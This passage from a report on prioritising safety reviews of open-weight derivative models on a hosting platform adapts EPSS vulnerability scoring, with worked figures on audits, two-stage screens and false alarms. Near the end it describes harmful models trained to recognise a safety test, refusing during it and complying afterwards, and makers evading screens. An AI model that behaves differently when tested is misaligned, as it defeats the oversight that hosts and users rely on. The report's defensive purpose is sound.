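Random audits are the most direct way to deal with selective labels and feedback. If every derivative has a known chance of full review, a host can estimate how many harmful models its score misses, even if the chances differ. For example, if advertised uncensored models have a 1 in 2 chance and coding assistants a 1 in 100 chance, the host can count each harmful uncensored model it finds twice and each harmful coding assistant 100 times. The estimate will be noisy, because finding one more harmful coding assistant adds 100 to the estimated total. Random audits also use expert time on mostly harmless models. If 2% of models are harmful, reviewers would examine about 50 for each harmful one they find.

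Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by making test models themselves. They know which ones contain a backdoor or were trained on harmful data, and can train harmless versions with the same settings for comparison. They can also use these models to measure a test's accuracy. If a tester catches 18 of 20 models with a planted fault and wrongly flags two of 20 without it, a clean result should cut the odds that a model has the fault to about a ninth of what they were. With so few models, however, the true effect could be as small as halving the odds. Test models also cover only the faults their makers thought of, and someone has to keep the dangerous ones secure.

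Lawful proxies are necessary when the real examples are illegal, as with adapters trained on children's faces. But a score can become very good at predicting the proxy without getting better at predicting the harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common belief that adding data can only improve a risk score. For example, if a host uses past removals as its proxy, adding the wording of each model's page would probably improve its predictions of removals, because moderators read that wording. But it might also push dangerous models with harmless-looking pages further down the queue.

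Using several judges can reduce labelling errors. If three judges each mislabel 20% of answers independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time and the host pays three times as much. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that evaluating language models with other language models can add uncertainty unless the results are checked by people or against objective tasks. A host could have subject experts label a few hundred randomly chosen answers from each kind of test. Subject knowledge is needed because subtly dangerous medical advice, for example, can look sensible to non-experts.

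## Choosing the review order under a fixed budget

A host must decide what to review before it has better labels. Software security teams face a similar choice every month, because researchers publish far more software flaws than any company can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Many teams now use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public score that Jacobs and colleagues helped build, to choose what to fix first.

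### How software teams rank flaws

EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. Its operators score every flaw in the main public catalogue and update the scores daily. The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477 features of each flaw. More than a thousand only record which company made the software. The rest include the type of weakness, words in the description, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. As a group, the features for published exploit code affect the score most. All of this information is public and easy to collect, much like what a host can read on a model's page.

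EPSS also has a large record of outcomes to learn from. Four organisations with sensors on networks around the world supplied 6.4 million observations, each a date on which someone tried to exploit a particular flaw. Over six and a half years, these attempts targeted 12,243 of the catalogue's 192,035 flaws, or 6.4%.

To test EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and counted which ones people tried to exploit over the next 30 days. They call the detection rate "coverage", precision "efficiency", and the share of all flaws that a team would have to fix "effort". The table compares EPSS with CVSS, an older scale that rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and with the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

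| Which flaws the team fixes | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, with the cutoff set for similar effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | about 45% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Government list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

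(The two approximate efficiency figures follow from other numbers in the paper.)

A team that uses EPSS can match the coverage of the "CVSS of 7 or more" rule with about an eighth of the work. It can also set the cutoff to suit its capacity. A small team might fix only flaws that score 0.36 or more and accept missing a third of the targets, while a larger team might lower the cutoff to catch nine in ten. The government list is fairly precise but covers very little, and the same is probably true of a host's list of models it has already removed.

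Jacobs and colleagues also checked whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that people try to exploit about 30% of the flaws with a score of 0.3, and so on. The average squared difference between score and outcome was 0.0162, which they describe as very low. It is low partly because exploitation attempts are rare. Giving every flaw a score of 4%, roughly the share that people tried to exploit that month, would have produced about 0.038. EPSS cuts that error by more than half, which is good but less impressive than 0.0162 suggests on its own.

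The current version of EPSS, the fifth, was released on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. By the developer's own figures, it reached 0.633 on a measure where perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.025, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. In a press release, Empirical Security (2026) adds that only about 1 in 40 published flaws is ever exploited. That doesn't match the 6.4% that Jacobs and colleagues found, and may describe the share exploited within a single test period. By either figure, exploited flaws are about as rare as harmful models may be on a hub.

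### What hosts of AI models lack

The biggest difference between predicting attacks on software flaws and predicting risk from open-weight models is the record of outcomes. A sensor on a company's network can detect an attack whether or not it succeeds, but as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month. A host that could do 60 full model reviews a month would have 720 labels after a year.

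Even the EPSS labels have gaps. The sensors detect only attacks that someone has programmed them to detect, and mostly those that arrive over a network. They can't distinguish criminals from researchers, and they count attempts against systems that don't have the flaw. CERT/CC, a software security group that reviewed the second version, warned that EPSS applies much more narrowly than people might expect.

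EPSS's operators also learn within 30 days whether their predictions were right. This let them notice that the third version had become slightly less accurate over two years and train a replacement. A host without regular new labels wouldn't notice such a decline.

A catalogue number always refers to the same software flaw, but anyone can change a derivative model and republish it under another name. Installing a patch also closes the flaw on a company's own machines, whereas removing a model from a host doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Patching has a milder form of the same limitation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, US federal agencies that patch the most serious flaws must also check whether attackers got in first, because a patch rarely removes an intruder. Similarly, a host that removes a widely used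 model would have to look for copies and warn the people who downloaded it.

A host can still copy EPSS's developers, who score everything centrally, publish coverage alongside effort, and let users set a cutoff that suits their capacity. But the host's probabilities will be much rougher because it has to estimate them from few reviews.

### The ranking rule

EPSS covers only likelihood. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the score does not estimate how much damage an attack would do or account for an organisation's own defences. CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a US government guide, therefore uses EPSS as one part of a formula in which risk is likelihood times impact. A recent directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies to consider whether a system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the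 attack, and how much control it gives them.

For a derivative, the corresponding formula is

expected harm = p × S × E.

Here p is the probability that the model is harmful. S is the severity, the average harm per download if the model is harmful. A host can estimate S partly from worst-case tests of the base model. E is the exposure, the number of future downloads the host expects, including those of repackaged copies.

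A review prevents harm only if the host acts on it, so the priority for review is

priority = p × S × E × c,

where c is the chance that, if the model is harmful, a review leads the host to take some action that it would not have taken otherwise. The "if" matters. Without it, c would already include the probability that the model is harmful, and the formula would count p twice.

The three models below are invented, and S is 1 for each of them.

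| Model | p | E | Expected harm | c | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared, almost surely harmful, rarely downloaded | 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 0.8 | 152 |
| Doubtful coding assistant | 0.05 | 500,000 | 25,000 | 0.8 | 20,000 |
| Declared uncensored model | 0.95 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 0.02 | 9,500 |

The coding assistant is probably harmless, but it has more than 130 times the priority of the rarely downloaded model because a mistake about it would affect many more people. The potential harm from the rarely downloaded model would have to be over 130 times as severe for it to be reviewed first. This can happen, for instance, if the model is far more capable or specialises in a much worse kind of harm.

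The declared uncensored model has by far the highest expected harm, but it ranks below the coding assistant because the host would learn very little from a review confirming what the model's page already says, that it doesn't refuse requests. The result changes nothing if the host's rules allow such models, and if they don't, the host can act on the declaration and a short test. The host should therefore decide about this model first, without a full review. A review is more useful if the host needs to find out whether the model has gained a dangerous skill, because its page doesn't settle that.

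Anthropic's advice to software teams follows a similar order. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes Anthropic as recommending that teams first patch everything on the government's list of known exploited flaws, then use EPSS to choose among the rest.

Multiplying by downloads assumes that harm grows in proportion to them. That is reasonable for a backdoor or bad medical advice, where every user is a possible victim. It works less well for a catastrophe that one determined user could cause. If each downloader has a chance q of causing it, the chance that at least one does is

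1 − (1 − q)ᴱ.

With q at 1 in 10,000, this is about 2% for 200 downloads and almost 100% for 500,000. The popular model's exposure then counts 50 times as much as the other's, rather than 2,500 times. The coding assistant would still rank above the rarely downloaded model, but by a factor of less than three. For the most severe harms, a host should therefore give less weight to popularity.

The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability, which most scores for models are not. Suppose a classifier was trained on a set in which half the models were harmful, as UFinder was, and gives a derivative a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the models in the queue are harmful, the host has to multiply these odds by 0.02/0.98, which gives about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. A host that used 0.9 directly would overstate this model's expected harm almost sixfold. The correction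 assumes that the harmful and harmless models in the queue each resemble their counterparts in the training set.

Some models also take longer to review than others, perhaps a week instead of a day, so the host should divide each model's priority by its review time and rank the models by the result.

### How prevalence limits a screen

For most models, p has to come from a screen, and a flagged model is less likely to be harmful when harmful models are rarer. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested had a best detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate. In a queue of 10,000 models where 1% are harmful, it would flag about 56 of the 100 harmful models and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 36% of the flagged models would be harmful.

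With the same tools, the agent detected 60.1% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. In the same queue, it would flag four more harmful models and 396 more harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 11%. The table shows the same calculation for other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Flagged at 1% false positives (harmful / harmless) | Precision | Flagged at 5% false positives (harmful / harmless) | Precision |
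|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 / 100 | 5% | 6 / 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 56 / 99 | 36% | 60 / 495 | 11% |
| 5% | 281 / 95 | 75% | 300 / 475 | 39% |

Suppose the team can review 60 of the flagged models and picks them at random. At 1% prevalence, it would find about 22 harmful models if the false positive rate is 1%, but only six or seven if the rate is 5%. The published audits covered too few harmless models to establish which rate to expect, so a host should measure false positives on its own uploads before scheduling reviews.

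### Two screens and 60 reviews

A second screen can remove most of the false alarms. In an invented example, a host has 3,000 distinct new models a month after grouping copies with their originals. Of these, 60 (2%) are harmful, and the host can do 60 full reviews a month. The first screen uses few resources, detects 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The host runs the second screen only on models that the first one flagged. This screen uses more resources, detects 80% of the harmful models it checks and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The two screens make independent errors in this example.

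| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct models | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 48 | 147 | 195 |
| Flagged by both screens | 38 | 15 | 53 |

The reviewers can examine all 53 remaining models and would find about 38 harmful ones. If they picked 60 of the 3,000 at random, they would expect to find about one. If they had only the first screen and picked 60 of its 195 flagged models at random, they would find about 15. The second screen more than doubles the number they find, although the host applies it to only 6.5% of the models.

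The host could instead run both screens on every model and review anything that either one flagged. This would flag 96% of the harmful models, about 58, but also about 426 harmless ones. If the reviewers chose 60 of these 484 at random, they would find about seven harmful models. With a small budget, reviewing only the models that both screens flag works much better, even though it misses more harmful models.

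About 22 harmful models never reach the reviewers in the two-stage version. The first screen misses 12 and the second misses the other 10. The host can look for these by using its seven remaining reviews each month on models drawn at random from the 2,947 that the screens passed over.

Using seven reviews for random audits only slightly reduces the number of harmful models the host finds. If the host spent those seven reviews on models that only the first screen had flagged, it would find one more harmful model about every two months. Random audits find one about every 19 months, but they are the only reviews that let the host measure what the screens miss.

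However, showing with 95% confidence that under 1% of the unflagged models are harmful takes about 300 clean audits, or about 43 months at seven a month. After a year, 84 clean audits would show only that the share is below about 3.5%. Getting 300 clean audits is also unlikely in this example, because the true share is 0.73%, which gives an 89% chance that at least one of the 300 would find a harmful model.

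By the end of 43 months, the early results would also describe models and methods that few people still use. At 20 audits a month, the host would reach 300 in 15 months, but it would have only 40 reviews left each month for the 53 flagged models. If it chose those 40 at random, it would find nine or ten fewer harmful models a month. As a compromise, the host could do 20 audits a month for the first year, when it knows least about its screens, and fewer after that.

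### When the screens share blind spots

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the screens make independent errors. If the second screen instead flagged every model that the first one flagged, it could still have an 80% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate when tested alone, but all 195 models would reach the reviewers. The reviewers would have no way to choose among them, so 60 reviews would find about 15 harmful models, the same as with the first screen alone, rather than 38.

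A host would soon notice this, because the second screen would remove almost no models. A type of harm that neither screen can detect is much harder to notice. Suppose 20 of the 60 harmful models are medical assistants that give dangerous advice in response to ordinary questions, and both screens send only openly harmful requests. The 80% detection rates then apply only to the other 40 harmful models. About 26 of these would reach the reviewers, and the host would miss 34 harmful models in all.

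Both screens could still look excellent in tests if the test models didn't include any medical assistants of this kind. The reviewers would also have less work, with about 40 flagged models a month. If the host used the 20 spare reviews for random audits, it would find one of the missed models about every four months. With only seven audits a month, it would take about a year to find one.

Adding a third screen that uses the same kind of requests wouldn't help. A host should choose screens that rely on different evidence, such as one that examines changed weights and one that examines behaviour. It should also test both on the same set of known models and count how many models both get wrong, because this number can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

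### Cutoffs and rankings

EPSS's operators publish probabilities without sorting them into categories such as "high" or "critical", so every team has to choose its own cutoff. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS Thresholds*, a practitioners' guide, suggests starting at around 10% and adjusting for the team's data and capacity. A host shouldn't copy that number, because EPSS estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw, which is unrelated to the chance that a model is harmful.

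With a fixed cutoff, the workload changes with the number of uploads. If uploads in the invented example doubled to 6,000 a month, about 106 models would pass both screens and the host would have to leave 46 of them unreviewed. Ranking the models by priority would at least let the host choose which 46 to leave.

A pure ranking has the opposite problem in a quiet month. With only 1,000 uploads, about 18 models would pass both screens, but the reviewers would still work through the top 60, and the other 42 would mostly be weak candidates. A sensible combination is to rank models by priority, stop at a minimum value, and use any leftover reviews for random audits.

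Ranking by priority also helps when a risk score is as coarse as the auditing agent's, because a host with 100 models at the same score can still order them by severity and exposure.

A cutoff is more useful than a ranking for decisions that affect publishers directly. If a host requires a safety test from every publisher whose model reaches a certain score, it treats publishers whose models score the same equally. Under a ranking, whether a publisher has to provide one would depend on what other people uploaded that week.

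### Scores that go out of date

A new model has no downloads, so its priority is close to zero unless the host estimates how popular it will become. Suppose the host gives a new coding assistant a 5% chance of being harmful and expects 100 downloads. Its expected harm is 5% of 100, or 5, so nobody reviews it. If the host later expects another 500,000 downloads, the expected harm rises to 25,000, although the model hasn't changed.

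EPSS's operators recalculate every score daily for a similar reason, since someone may publish attack code for a flaw that everyone had ignored for years. A host can update exposure daily too, because it already has the download counts and doesn't have to rerun any screen. These updates should include models that the host passed over earlier. Monthly re-scoring would be too slow for a case like the malicious copy of OpenAI's privacy tool, which topped the trending list within a day.

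The formula uses future downloads because a review can't prevent harm from copies that people already have. A model with 500,000 past downloads that few people now download may deserve less attention than one with 5,000 downloads and a count that doubles every day. A host could rescore a model when its downloads grow tenfold, when a popular program adds it to its catalogue, or when many accounts start to repackage it.

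Other events affect p rather than E. If reviewers find one derivative harmful, the host should raise p for other derivatives from the same maker or trained on the same data. If a publisher replaces a model's files, the old verdict no longer applies and the model should go through the screens again.

### Makers who learn the score

Once people know how a score works, some of them will try to get a low one. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers might feed EPSS false signals, for instance through posts on Twitter or GitHub, or switch to flaws with low scores because they expect defenders to leave these unfixed. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence of either, and thought that using many separate sources made false signals less effective.

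A host has more reason to worry, because the maker of a model controls much of the evidence about it. Someone uploading a harmful model can choose its name, tags, declared parent and weights, and can test it against any public screen first, whereas someone who exploits a software flaw usually didn't write its description or choose its catalogue entry.

In the invented example, if makers learned to evade the first screen so that it detected only 40% of harmful models, the two screens together would flag 34 harmful models a month instead of 53. Staff might conclude that harmful uploads had become less common, when the number missed had risen from 22 to 41. Seven random audits a month would find one of the missed models about every ten months. If the host used all 26 of its spare reviews for audits, it would find one about every three months.

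A maker can't avoid random audits by getting a low score, so a host should continue them even if they rarely find anything. The host can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. A maker can change a tag in seconds, but has to train a model to recognise a test if it is to refuse harmful requests during the test and answer them afterwards.

Secrecy makes the screen somewhat harder to evade. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, the organisation behind EPSS doesn't share its data, model or code, but an academic paper describes the general technique and the results. A host could similarly publish the kinds of evidence it uses and its measured error rates, while keeping the exact test requests and cutoffs private. Outsiders could then judge whether the system works well, though they would have to trust the host's figures. The publisher of a flagged model would also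 need enough detail to contest a mistake, and some of that detail would help others evade the screen.

### The cost of wrongly flagging legitimate work

When EPSS gives a high score to a flaw that nobody attacks, a company wastes some time on a patch. A false alarm about a model affects the person who made it, and how badly depends on what the host does before the review. In the two-stage example, 15 harmless models a month would go to full review. If the host reviewed them without restricting them, most of the makers would never know. If the host blocked every model that the first screen flagged until someone cleared it, 147 harmless models would be held up each month.

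A host can work out when blocking is justified. Let H be the harm that it would prevent by blocking a harmful model during the wait, and L the loss it would cause by blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)L.

After the first screen, 48 of the 195 flagged models are harmful, so p is about 25% and blocking makes sense only if H is more than three times L. After both screens, p is about 72% and H needs to be only more than about 0.4 times L. A flag can therefore justify a review without justifying taking the model offline. A host can often choose a milder step, such as leaving the model available but keeping it off the trending list until the review is finished.

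False alarms also tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of models. A screen for hacking knowledge will flag models built to defend networks, and a screen trained mostly on English may treat odd answers in a less widely spoken language as dangerous. Suppose 200 of the 2,940 harmless models are defensive security tools, and half of the first screen's 147 false alarms concern them. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but it is about 37% for the security tools and under 3% for the other harmless models. Developers of security tools might reasonably move to another host.

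To find out whether this is happening, a host has to record the result of every review by type of model, including reviews that found no problem. It can then set a separate cutoff for a group with many false alarms, or send that group's flagged models to a reviewer who knows the field. A higher cutoff for security tools would give makers of harmful models a reason to describe them as security tools, so the host would have to include more of that group in its random audits.
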